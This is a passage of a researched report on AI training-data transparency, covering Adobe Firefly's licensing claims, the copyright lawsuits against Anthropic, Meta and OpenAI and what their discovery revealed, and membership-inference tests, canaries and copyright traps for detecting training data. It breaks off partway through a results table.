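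Adobe's licence claim could still be true even if Firefly learned indirectly from unlicensed work. Suppose Midjourney learned from an illustrator's drawings without her permission, and somebody uses it to make a picture in her style and licenses the picture to Adobe through Adobe Stock. Adobe has permission from the uploader but not from the illustrator, and the licence records only what the uploader declared. A buyer who read that Firefly learned from licensed images, unlike Midjourney, would probably conclude, wrongly, that drawings like hers had not influenced Firefly.

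The Decoder's *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images, but it's complicated* called Adobe technically correct but not fully transparent. The licences may also have been questionable, since Midjourney's terms prohibited using its images to train AI models.

The phrase "commercially safe" could mislead buyers too. Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (2024), thought the AI images probably didn't make Firefly less commercially safe. Adobe also promises to cover copyright claims over Firefly's pictures for some business customers. A bank that only wants to avoid a lawsuit therefore gets roughly what Adobe advertised. But an art director who doesn't want to benefit from scraped drawings might wrongly read the phrase as a promise that she won't.

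Tushnet added that Adobe didn't have to reveal its sources as long as it wasn't misleading consumers. Since the FTC judges an ad by its overall impression, Adobe would have trouble defending any ad that contrasted Firefly's training data with Midjourney's without mentioning the AI images in Firefly's.

### What Adobe discloses now

Adobe still treats AI-generated stock images as possible training data. In September 2026, it paid contributors a bonus for content it had "considered for training", including AI-generated content (Adobe, 2026). Contributors can't opt out. Content that was "considered" may not have been used, so a photographer who receives the bonus can't be sure that Firefly was trained on her pictures.

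Adobe's (2025) European summary for Firefly Image Model 5 is more informative than the company's marketing. The table compares three of the claims on Adobe's website with the facts in the summary and in Adobe's notes for contributors.

| Adobe's claim | What a reader might assume | What Adobe's documents show |
|---|---|---|
| "We do not mine content from the web" | Adobe took no pictures from websites | It searched sites such as Flickr for public-domain images and downloaded them, but didn't use a crawler |
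| Adobe trains only where it has "permission or rights" | Every artist whose work shaped the model agreed | For an AI-generated stock image, the permission comes from the person who uploaded it |
| "We compensate creators who contribute to Adobe Stock" | Adobe pays everyone whose work it uses | It also used OpenImages, a public dataset of images under permissive licences |

Even the European summary doesn't show how many of the stock images were AI-generated. The form covers only synthetic data that the developer created or had created for it. A Midjourney picture that a stranger uploaded to Adobe Stock falls outside that definition, so Adobe can count it as licensed data and just tick a box. The AI Accountability Lab's *Adobe Firefly* (2026) praised the summary and gave it a C+ for transparency overall, but the section on private datasets, which include licensed ones, scored only about 17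 out of 100.

In August 2026, Adobe (2026) published a summary for Firefly Video Model 2 that lists a new source of synthetic data, "Vendor proprietary workflows and models". The summary doesn't name the vendors. If one of them trained its model on scraped pictures, Firefly has again been trained indirectly on unlicensed work. To get Fairly Trained's certification, Adobe would have to find out whether any vendor had done this.

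### The lawsuits over SlimLM

Recent lawsuits over Adobe's training data focus on SlimLM, its family of small text models for phones and laptops. In February 2026 an author sued over pirated books in the training data (Bloomberg Law, *Adobe Hit With Copyright Suit Over Training AI on Pirated Books*, 2026). In April a pension fund, SEIU Pension Plan Master Trust, sued Adobe's executives and directors on the company's behalf. Its *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) cites Adobe's own research, which names the public dataset SlimPajama as the training data. The fund alleges that SlimPajama is a cleaned copy of another dataset that contained Books3, a large collection of pirated books.

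Another shareholder suit in June accused executives of misleading investors about the content used to train Adobe's models, according to Daily Journal's *Adobe hit with derivative suit over AI training claims* (2026).

Adobe's promises about licensed images covered Firefly, not SlimLM, but a customer who knew Adobe as the company that pays artists might not have thought to ask about its text models. The writers suing Adobe in *Tanzer v Adobe Inc* (2026) accept that Firefly learned from licensed images whose creators get a yearly payment. They argue that since Adobe pays photographers, it knows it should pay novelists too.

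The plaintiffs could trace SlimLM's data because Adobe's researchers had named a dataset that anyone could examine. Outsiders had to rely on employees' messages and leaks to learn about the AI-generated images in Firefly's training data.

### Publishing the whole dataset

A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by letting anyone download its training data. In 2025 the research group EleutherAI and its partners did so with the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. Engadget's *It turns out you can train AI models without copyrighted material* reports that researchers from 14 institutions took part and the eight terabytes of text include 130,000 books from the Library of Congress. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on this text performed about as well as a Meta model of similar size from 2023.

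A novelist can search such a collection for her own sentences without relying on the developer's word. Researchers can search all of it, not just a sample, for pirated books and false licences. If somebody copied the novelist's book onto a website and marked it as free to use, the collection's compilers might not notice, but she would recognise it.

Publishing a training set doesn't prove that the authors agreed to its use, since people can publish pirated books as easily as public-domain ones. It also doesn't prove that the set is complete. A developer could post eight terabytes of old books and government reports, train on those plus a pirate library to get a better model, and the published data would look the same. Publication does make such a lie riskier, because it commits the developer to a definite list. If the model recites long passages from a novel that isn't on the list, the developer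 will have to explain how it learned them. Proving that no other data was used requires evidence from the training itself, which a later section covers.

Adobe couldn't publish its stock library in this way without giving away the pictures that it and its contributors sell. But each picture already has a public page, and Adobe could have marked there whether Firefly had trained on it. Since AI-generated images carry a label, outsiders could then have counted how many Firefly had trained on without help from Adobe's employees. They would still have had to trust that Adobe had marked every picture it used.

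## What court cases have revealed about training data

Outsiders learned about the AI-generated images in Firefly's training data from leaked messages, but they can't rely on leaks. A lawsuit can give them a right to see a developer's internal documents. During discovery, a stage of American lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant evidence the other requests, even if it is damaging. Much of what the public knows about pirated books in training data comes from copyright cases against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

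### What a plaintiff can demand

A plaintiff's lawyers can request documents, send written questions, and ask the developer to admit or deny specific facts. They can also question employees under oath, including a witness the company must choose and prepare to speak on its behalf. In February 2024, two months after suing OpenAI, The New York Times asked for a "complete listing of every data sample" in the company's training datasets, according to a motion by the News Plaintiffs (2026), the group of publishers suing OpenAI. Neither the European form nor California's law requires such a list.

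Internal messages are often the most revealing evidence because employees wrote them for each other rather than for customers or regulators. In October 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling discovery in the OpenAI case, ordered the company to hand over Slack messages and emails about training and about its deletion of pirated books (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion*, 2025). Five months later, she ordered it to produce parts of its president's journal (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

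Developers can withhold confidential exchanges with their lawyers about legal advice. They must usually hand over trade secrets, though under a secrecy order that lets the other side's lawyers and experts read the material but not publish it.

Lying under oath is a crime, and a company that is being sued must stop routinely deleting relevant files. If it hides or destroys evidence, the judge can make it pay the other side's costs, bar it from using certain evidence, or tell the jury to treat a disputed fact as proved. The last penalty matters most here because it can stop a developer from benefiting by deleting a dataset. Judges can also act against plaintiffs. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that the plaintiffs withdrew a key study after the court granted a motion alleging that their lawyers had funded it without disclosing this.

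### Anthropic's library

Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. *Order on Fair Use* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what they found about how the company got its books. In early 2021 Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew were pirated. That June he downloaded at least five million more copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library. A year later Anthropic downloaded at least two million from another pirate library, the Pirate Library Mirror. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of buying books.

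Anthropic later became "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books, for legal reasons, but kept them. It also spent many millions of dollars on printed books, which contractors cut up and scanned.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that it was fair use for Anthropic to train on the plaintiffs' books and to scan books it had bought, but that it had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. The legal result therefore depended on where each copy came from. Anthropic's library held three pirated copies of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Lost Night* and a scan of a copy it had paid for. Nobody could have told these copies apart by testing the finished model.

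The ruling gives less detail about which books trained which models. Anthropic's engineers chose different parts of each pirated collection for different models. The company had given the authors a spreadsheet showing the mix of data behind various models, but took it back in April 2025. It also said it couldn't count all its copying. Alsup held these gaps against Anthropic because the company had to prove that its use was fair.

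Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. Authors could search a public list for their titles, which gave them something close to the item-by-item answers of level 2a. The list must have been much easier to compile because Anthropic had downloaded catalogues of titles, authors and book numbers along with the two largest pirate collections.

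The list can still mislead authors. It leaves out books without a timely US copyright registration, so a novelist whose book isn't on it can't conclude that Anthropic never had it. It also covers books that Anthropic downloaded, whether or not it trained on them, so an author who finds her book there knows where Anthropic got one copy, but not whether it used the book to train Claude.

### Meta and LibGen

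Meta said in its February 2023 paper on the first Llama model that it had used only publicly available data, and it named Books3 as one of the datasets. Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and other authors sued Meta that summer. They could cite the paper as evidence, and would have had much less to cite if Meta had described its data more vaguely.

Discovery in a copyright case against Meta showed that the company had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences for books, according to Publishers Weekly's *Meta wins AI copyright case but judge writes roadmap for authors' revenge*. When talks with publishers stalled in spring 2023, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approved the use of unlicensed material, and the company downloaded books from LibGen and another pirate library.

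One Meta engineer wrote that using a company laptop for these downloads "doesn't feel right", according to a Wired article quoted in the forum post *Kate Knibbs reports in Wired magazine*. Another employee warned that news coverage of Meta's use of a dataset it knew to be pirated "may undermine our negotiating position with regulators".

The authors also cited an email about ways to reduce Meta's legal exposure. One proposal was to search the LibGen files for words such as "stolen" and "pirated". Farrell's *Departing from history to share a very personal story* quotes another line from the email: "We would not disclose use of Libgen datasets used to train."

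Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Approved AI Training on Pirated Books, Filings Say* (2025) also reports the plaintiffs' allegation that an employee admitted removing copyright information from the books to "conceal widespread copyright infringement". This is weaker evidence of concealment than the email. Developers routinely remove repetitive text, such as headers and page numbers, because a model learns little from it, and an engineer could have removed copyright notices for the same reason. An engineering reason for not telling the public about LibGen is much harder to find.

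Meta won the case in June 2025, largely because the authors had too little evidence that Llama harmed the market for their books. The judge was deciding whether Meta was allowed to copy the books, not whether it had described its data honestly. A copyright case can therefore expose a misleading description without penalising it.

### The books OpenAI deleted

In *Opinion & Order*, Stein (2026), the district judge in the OpenAI case, wrote that an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from LibGen in 2018 and that the company made two datasets from them, Books1 and Books2, which it used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 had called the datasets "two internet-based books corpora".

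OpenAI deleted both datasets in mid-2022, before anyone had sued. In March 2024 its lawyers wrote that it had deleted them "due to their non-use". In January 2025 an OpenAI lawyer testified that the company's legal counsel had been involved in the decision. OpenAI then withdrew its statements about non-use and argued that all its reasons for the deletion were confidential legal matters. It said its letters had not been "intended to describe all the reasons for the removal".

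Wang decided that OpenAI had given up its right to keep the lawyers' messages secret. Stein overruled her in February 2026 because the words "due to non-use" hadn't revealed any legal advice. The public therefore still doesn't know why OpenAI deleted the books. If non-use was one of several reasons, the lawyers' first letter was true but incomplete.

The reasons could matter a great deal to the authors, because a jury can award up to $150,000 per work if it finds that a developer infringed copyright wilfully. OpenAI has recovered versions of both datasets and handed them over, though the authors say these are incomplete.

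### What "publicly available" covers

Developers often describe their training data as "publicly available", a phrase that can cover pirated books. The table compares four public descriptions with what the lawsuits revealed. The Llama 3 description comes from Meta's announcement of the model, and the Claude 3 description comes from Anthropic's technical report.

| Model | What the developer told the public | What emerged in court | Assessment |
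|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | The data included "two internet-based books corpora" | Both came from LibGen | True but unhelpful |
| First Llama (2023) | All the data was publicly available, including Books3 | Books3 was a pirated collection | Informative about the source, silent about piracy |
| Llama 3 (2024) | All the data came from publicly available sources | Zuckerberg had approved the use of unlicensed books, and an email proposed not disclosing LibGen | Incomplete, apparently on purpose |
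| Claude 3 (2024) | The data included "publicly available information on the Internet" | Anthropic trained various models on parts of three pirated collections | Incomplete if Claude 3 was one of them |

None of these descriptions was clearly false. Anyone with an internet connection could download books from LibGen, so in that sense the books were publicly available. In a filing quoted by Publishers Lunch, the authors suing Meta complained that the company treated "public availability" as a "get out of jail free card".

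Researchers have an honest use for the phrase "publicly available." Meta's first Llama paper contrasted its data with private collections that other laboratories couldn't obtain. A researcher who wanted to repeat Meta's work needed to know whether she could download the same files, and she could download Books3. But an author wants to know whether the owner put the text online or somebody else did, and the phrase could mean either.

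How a developer obtained its copies of works has legal consequences. The European copyright exception for text and data mining applies only to works that are "lawfully accessible". In Anthropic's case, the distinction between bought and pirated copies led to a $1.5 billion settlement. A developer that calls its data "publicly available" therefore doesn't disclose whether it obtained the copies lawfully, which is one of the facts that most affect whether it owes authors money.

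The FTC might consider the phrase "publicly available information on the Internet" deceptive. Under its rule, a seller is liable for any reasonable meaning that is false, and many people would reasonably take the phrase to mean ordinary websites. The argument is stronger for a page aimed at customers than for a technical paper, whose readers probably knew what Books3 was.

A clearer description would separate text that its owner had put online for anyone to read from text that somebody else had copied there. Developers couldn't sort every web page this way, but they could easily do it for a pirate library such as Books3, which Mann knew was pirated when he downloaded it.

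### A room in San Francisco

The New York Times and other publishers wanted to search OpenAI's training data for their own articles. In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it did "not currently have tools to search" the data efficiently. It offered to let the publishers search the data themselves in a controlled environment, using laptops in a single room in San Francisco.

In November 2024 the News Plaintiffs (2024) and OpenAI sent the court a joint letter giving different accounts of the first weeks of the publishers' search of OpenAI's training data, which ran to hundreds of terabytes. The publishers had spent 27 person-days searching and had found millions of their works, but complained of nearly a dozen interruptions in the first week. OpenAI blamed badly written searches by the publishers' consultants and said the interruptions ended once they followed its advice. It also said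 it had first made the data available in June, four months before the publishers' first visit.

Later that month, OpenAI's engineers deleted search results that the publishers had stored on one of the machines. The Verge's *OpenAI accidentally erases potential evidence in training data lawsuit* (2024) reports that the publishers' lawyers had by then spent more than 150 hours on the work. The deletion seems to have been accidental, but it shows a weakness of inspecting data on the developer's own equipment. Although the publishers chose what to search for, OpenAI controlled the machines, the software and the results.

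The publishers thought OpenAI should have to say which of their works it had used. OpenAI objected that they were asking it to answer nearly 500 million separate requests about some 20 million works. That is about 25 requests per work, presumably much the same for each. The publishers had supplied titles, web addresses and full texts, so a computer could have done most of the matching, though OpenAI would still have needed a rule for partial copies and edited versions.

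In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They alleged that the company had searched for their content several times without telling them, in a programme called Project Giraffe, while claiming that such searches were impractical. They based this largely on the second deposition of an OpenAI employee, Vincent Monaco, which Wang had ordered after finding him badly prepared for the first.

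The public version of the motion blacks out most of Monaco's answers, so outsiders can't tell whether the earlier searches would have done what the publishers needed. OpenAI had told the court in 2025 that the Giraffe tool didn't fit the publishers' request. *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine discovery practices. The word "efficiently" also gives OpenAI some protection, because a company with a slow search tool could truthfully say it had no efficient one.

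The motion also accuses OpenAI of deleting billions of ChatGPT conversations, some of them after the court had ordered it to keep them. Those conversations might have shown the model reproducing articles, and the publishers want the jury to hear that they contained substantial copying. This would help the publishers prove what ChatGPT produced, but not which articles OpenAI trained it on.

PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the publishers had counted 10.8 million articles taken, while OpenAI had counted 24 word-for-word reproductions in a sample of 20 million conversations. The publishers dispute the sample. But if OpenAI's count is roughly right, someone who could see only ChatGPT's answers would have found almost no sign of those articles.

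Both sides have asked Stein to decide the main questions without a trial. The central dispute is now whether the copying was fair use. Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's supporters include the US government.

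### Sealed files and early endings

Lawyers learn far more from discovery than the public does. PPC Land found that redactions covered much of what each side in the OpenAI case considered its strongest material. The public saw the Meta messages after Judge Vince Chhabria refused to let the company keep them secret, but a different judge might have accepted more of Meta's redactions.

A settlement can also prevent evidence about training data from coming out. Because Anthropic settled, no jury would hear evidence about which pirated books had been used to train which versions of Claude. The authors who sued had good reason to accept, since Judge Alsup had already ruled that the training was legal and a trial could have left them with less money. But buyers who wanted to know what Claude was trained on got no answer. A developer with enough money can settle partly to keep such information private.

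Most creators never reach discovery, because they first need some grounds to sue. In a case that illustrates the problem, Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, sued Google in Budapest, alleging that it had trained its Gemini models on the company's articles and reproduced those articles in the chatbot's answers. The Hungarian court sent four questions, two of them about training, to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

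On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, recommended that they decline to answer those two questions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) gives his reasons: there was no evidence that Google had used the articles for training, and training isn't an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publisher's right covers.

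In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar wrote in a heading that "nothing supports the assumption" that Google had trained Gemini's models on Like Company's articles, but he accepted that the chatbot had presumably used them to answer questions. A publisher can ask a chatbot about the news and see its own reporting in the reply, but it can't watch Google assemble a training set. Most European courts also don't allow discovery as broad as American courts do, so Like Company couldn't simply demand a search of Google's data.

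A list of the websites Google had crawled might have supplied the missing evidence. The European summary form requires such a list, but the AI Accountability Lab's August review found none. Szpunar's opinion isn't binding, and the judges had not yet ruled when EconoTimes covered it in *EU Court Adviser Says Gemini Answers May Breach Press Publishers' Rights* (2026).

### Presuming that a work was used

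Some European politicians want to change who has to produce the evidence. On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament backed a report that calls for a register of every copyrighted work used to train AI models, including whether the artist had opted out (Euronews, *EU Parliament urges new rules to protect creative works from AI training*, 2026). The vote created no new legal duty, and a register would depend on developers to report their data honestly.

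French senators introduced a bill in December 2025 with a different remedy. If some evidence made it plausible that an AI system had used a protected work, a court would presume that it had, unless the developer proved otherwise. California's AB 412 would also have put the burden on developers, by letting copyright owners sue those that failed to answer their questions.

The reason for such a rule is that developers have the training data and authors don't. Alsup did something similar when he held gaps in Anthropic's records against the company, but only after the authors had obtained thousands of pages of evidence. A presumption would help creators at the start of a case, when they have little more than a suspicion. It would also remove an advantage of poor record-keeping, like the Brazilian court's treatment of unidentified timber.

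Which publishers could invoke a presumption of use would depend on how much evidence a court required first. Like Company could argue that if Gemini's chatbot could retrieve its articles, Google could probably have collected them for training too. Google could reply that looking up a page to answer a question is a separate process from training. Almost any news site could invoke the presumption if the chatbot's answers were enough, but very few could if the model had to reproduce an article without looking it up.

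Developers object that they can't prove something isn't in their training data. This objection, like the similar one to AB 412, is much weaker when a creator asks about one work and supplies the text. The publishers in San Francisco found millions of their articles within three weeks, on a system they were using for the first time.

The objection is stronger when the developer must show that it searched everything and had removed nothing beforehand. A court could ask for sworn testimony and records from the time of training, then decide whether to believe the developer, as it does in other disputes. But a small company that had deleted an old dataset to save storage might lose even if it had never used the book. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by applying the presumption only to data collected after the law took effect, so developers would know in advance which records to keep.

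A developer that failed to rebut the presumption wouldn't automatically owe damages, because it could still argue that it had a licence or that the law allowed the use. In Anthropic's case, the authors proved that the company had trained on their books, but Alsup ruled that the training was legal.

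## Testing a finished model for the data it was trained on

Most authors will never see a developer's files, but many can use its finished model. A model is usually slightly better at predicting text it was trained on than similar text it wasn't, so an outsider may be able to find signs that it was trained on a particular book without the developer's help. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this kind of test in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, using models built with commercial services from Google and Amazon, and treated it as a threat to privacy. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, and anyone who can show that a patient's record is in such a dataset learns that the patient was in hospital. Authors would like to use the same weakness as evidence that a model was trained on their work.

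### How a membership test works

To run a membership test on a language model, the tester feeds it a passage and records the probability the model gave each token based on the tokens before it. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, so better prediction means a lower loss. For example, the loss is 0.69 if the model gave every token a probability of one half, and 2.30 if it gave every token one tenth. Anyone can compute the loss for a model with downloadable weights, but a commercial service may return only text, without these probabilities.

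A low loss doesn't show that the developer trained the model on the passage, because some text is easy to predict. Almost any model will have a low loss on a standard copyright notice, while even a model trained on an experimental poem may have a high loss on it. Testers therefore compare the loss with another measure of how predictable the passage is, such as another model's loss on it or the passage's size after file compression.

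The ideal comparison is with the same model trained without the passage. Suppose a tester could train the model hundreds of times, half of them with the passage and half without. She could then calculate a likelihood ratio for the loss she observed in the developer's model:

likelihood ratio = (probability of this loss if the developer used the passage) ÷ (probability of this loss if it did not)

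If this loss turns up in 6 percent of the models trained with the passage and 2 percent of those trained without it, the ratio is 3. The tester sets a threshold and flags any passage whose ratio exceeds it. Raising the threshold reduces false positives, which are flagged passages that the developer never used, but it also causes the test to miss more of the passages that the developer did use.

An author who doesn't know a test's false positive rate can't tell how likely it is that a flagged novel was in the training data. Suppose a test detects 20 percent of the novels a developer used and wrongly flags 1 percent of the novels the developer didn't use, and that the developer used 5 percent of the novels authors ask about. Out of 1,000 novels, the developer used 50, and the test flags 10 of them. It also flags nine or ten of the other 950. A flagged novel therefore has only about a 51 percent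 chance of having been in the training data, although a judge who heard that the test had a 1 percent error rate might assume 99 percent. If the false positive rate were 5 percent, the chance would fall to 17 percent.

Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

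### Tests that barely beat a coin toss

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five membership tests on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on a public dataset called the Pile. No test scored above 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code.

They found two likely reasons. The first is that developers usually train a language model on an enormous dataset and go through it about once, so each text leaves little trace. The second is that text that wasn't used for training can share much of its wording with text that was. In medical papers that weren't in the training data, an average of 41 percent of the seven-word sequences also appeared somewhere in that data.

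Some earlier tests had scored above 0.8, but many researchers had built their comparison groups by date, treating articles from before a model's cutoff as used in training and later articles as unused. A program can often separate those groups without using the model, since an article about an event in 2023 can't be in a dataset from 2022. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting exam questions in training data, concludes that the reported success of membership tests on language models came largely from how researchers had built the two groups.

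### Why outsiders can't measure the false positive rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that better tests wouldn't solve the problem. To measure a test's false positive rate, an author has to know how the developer's model would have behaved if it hadn't been trained on her book. She can't train such a model herself because she doesn't have the rest of the data or the training method, and training it would cost far too much even if she had both.

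Researchers have proposed several substitutes. One is to compare articles published just before the cutoff date with those published just after it, since the two groups should be very similar. But the cutoff is only the date of the newest data. A developer with a cutoff in April 2023 may have last scraped a particular newspaper in 2022, so neither group would be in the training data. The method also can't help the author of an older book.

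Another proposed test compares how well the model predicts an author's published text with how well it predicts her private drafts. Zhang and colleagues object with a thought experiment. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" had been as likely as "Harry Potter". A developer then removes every excerpt of the books from its training data. Its model would still predict the published text better than a version about Leo Osborne, because it has learned about Harry Potter from encyclopedias, reviews and fan sites. The test would wrongly indicate that the developer had trained the model on the books.

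The same objection applies to a simpler kind of evidence. Some authors suing OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but a model could learn to do that from Wikipedia.

A developer's lawyers could also use a test to undermine an author's case. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag items that were not used in training but closely resemble one that was. If a test flagged a novel, the developer could run the same test on the unpublished sequel in front of the jury. If the test flagged the sequel too, the jury would have little reason to trust the first result, even if it was correct.

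### Four thousand models

The results might have been weak because the tests were, since a strong test requires training a model many times and few researchers can afford that. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, therefore trained more than 4,000 models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, on text from C4, a public web collection. In most of their tests they compared the target model with 128 others, each trained on a random half of the texts, which comes close to the ideal likelihood ratio.

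Under normal training conditions, the researchers' best score was 0.699, and the score for the largest model was only 0.553. Training a 140-million-parameter model on the same data ten times raised the score from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last.

Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 texts that their test had flagged most strongly for one model. The model had been trained on 713 of them. Half of all the texts tested were in the training data, so random guessing would have got about 500 right. If only 5 percent had been in it, and the test had performed equally well, only about 12 percent of the texts it flagged most strongly would have been training data. An author suing a large developer couldn't do even this well, because the test would require her to train 128 copies of the developer's model.

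### The 2026 experiments

Two studies from October 2026 used OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published. In the first, *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 tests on versions with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They matched the texts used in training with unused texts on vocabulary and, where they could, on date and quality. A program given only the words couldn't distinguish the two groups.

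The best tests averaged 0.68, where 0.5 is no better than chance. One of them was among the simplest, which adjusts the loss for how well the text compresses. Scores rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then levelled off, so larger models may not make detection much easier. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups of texts, some scores moved by as much as 0.42, more than twice the best tests' 0.18 margin over chance. A careless choice of comparison texts can therefore affect a score far more than whether the model was trained on the text.

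The second study, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), came closest to the ideal comparison. The researchers reran one stage of the 1-billion-parameter model's training, which covered 50 billion tokens between pretraining and fine-tuning. They had assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, nearly all real text, matched on source, length and difficulty, and they randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the training data. The institute's own version of the model had learned from the same data in the same order, except for the passages that the inserted documents replaced. The researchers therefore had a version of the model trained the same way but without the inserted documents, which Zhang and colleagues said an author could never get.

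Training did leave a trace. When the researchers inserted a document once and it was new to the model, it gained more than its partner in 85 percent of pairs. But the gain varied so much between documents that the test could rarely show whether a particular one had been inserted. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, it detected only 3.8 percent of the inserted documents. If a developer had trained on 5 percent of the documents in question, a flagged document would have a 17 percent chance of being one of them.

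A refined version of the test caught 8.8 percent. The original test caught 52 percent of short posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, once the researchers had set a separate threshold for that site.

Documents were also much easier to detect when the model had trained on them repeatedly. The test caught about 6 percent of scientific papers that the model had trained on once, 14 percent of those it had trained on twice, 41 percent at four times and 79 percent at eight. These figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level of repetition. A best-seller with many pirated copies online should therefore be easier to detect than a little-known novel, unless the developer removed the duplicates.

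The official fine-tuning left 89 percent of the average trace in place, so developers can't rely on fine-tuning to hide earlier training data. Later training on other data erased more of it, and documents inserted early in the stage kept at most 21 percent of their peak effect by the end. The experiment began after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, so a book that a developer used near the start of pretraining may well be harder to find than these results suggest.

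### One novel or a thousand articles

Tests work much better on collections than on single documents. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that membership tests succeed on language models only when the tester pools many documents. Pooling helps because random differences between documents average out, while the small effect of training remains. In the OLMo experiment, with 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80 percent chance of detecting that the developer had used a collection, at a false positive rate of 5 percent.

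Banaei and colleagues had the twin model. When they instead used a version trained on the same data in a different order, they needed 14 pairs, only slightly more than with the twin. With only the institute's published checkpoint from before this stage, they needed 87. A tester with enough computing power could train the reordered version if the developer had published its data and method, so Zhang and colleagues were slightly too pessimistic about open models like OLMo.

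These numbers depend on well-matched comparison texts. Banaei and colleagues took 13 scientific papers that they had left out of the training data and compared them with unused Stack Exchange posts. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 percent of trials. The model had learned from other scientific papers, which lowered its loss on the unused ones by an average of 0.042. Including a paper in the training data lowered the loss by only about another 0.023. Adding more papers to the test wouldn't correct this error, because the model's general training on science lowers its loss on all of them.

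A newspaper that compared its articles with blog posts might wrongly accuse a developer of using its work when the developer had trained only on other newspapers. For a fair comparison, it would need similar articles that it knew the developer hadn't used. Even its own unpublished drafts might differ too much from the finished versions.

A novelist with one book is in a weaker position than the newspaper. She could treat its chapters as a collection, but they share a style, a subject and a cast of characters, so the test's errors on them may not average out. Banaei and colleagues found that using more than the first 4,096 tokens of long scientific papers barely improved the results. They didn't test novels, but one very long document probably can't substitute for many separate ones.

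### Canaries

An author can avoid the problem of the unknown false positive rate by hiding a random string of characters, called a canary, in a web page before she publishes it. She generates 1,000 such strings and picks one at random to be the canary. Later she measures a model's loss on all 1,000. If the developer didn't train on her page, the canary has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss.

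This is true whatever the developer's data and methods are, so nobody has to retrain the model. Zhang and colleagues give the general rule that if the author accepts any rank up to *k* on a list of *N* strings, the false positive rate is at most *k*/*N*. Accepting any of the top ten out of 1,000 would raise that limit to 1 percent.

A lower false positive rate makes a positive result much stronger evidence. In the earlier example, the test detected 20 percent of used works, and the developer had used 5 percent of the works in question. If the false positive rate falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the chance that the developer used a flagged work rises from 51 to 91 percent.

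The author must be able to prove that she fixed the list and drew the string before the developer collected the page, which she could do by depositing both with a lawyer. The string must also be meaningless, so that people don't discuss it elsewhere as they do Harry Potter. Somebody also has to count the tests, because if 1,000 authors each check one canary against a model that used none of their pages, about one will get a false alarm, and she may be the only one who goes to court.

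Another method spreads the signal through the text as a watermark. A program uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into two lists, and slightly favours words from one list when it writes. A model trained on enough of this text will tend to favour the same words. Zhang and colleagues report that testers can detect this with high confidence when as little as 5 percent of the training text carries the watermark. But 5 percent of a 15-trillion-token dataset is 750 billion tokens, far more than any publisher owns. The method also requires a program to choose the words, which few novelists would accept.

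### What happened to the copyright traps

Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to their maps to catch rivals who copied them. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tried something similar with books, working with a team that was training CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on 3 trillion tokens of English, French and computer code. They inserted an artificial sentence into each of thousands of out-of-copyright books, varying the sentence's length and the number of times they repeated it.

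Meeus and colleagues first tried two existing membership tests on books without traps. The tests had scored 0.86 on one model and 0.88 on another in earlier work, but scored only 0.513 and 0.524 here. The researchers attributed the drop to their model's small size and large dataset. Part of it may also be because the earlier studies chose their comparison texts after the fact.

The table shows the scores (AUC) for the test that worked best on the traps.

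| Times repeated in the book | 25-token trap | 50-token trap | 100-token trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.510 | 0.550 |
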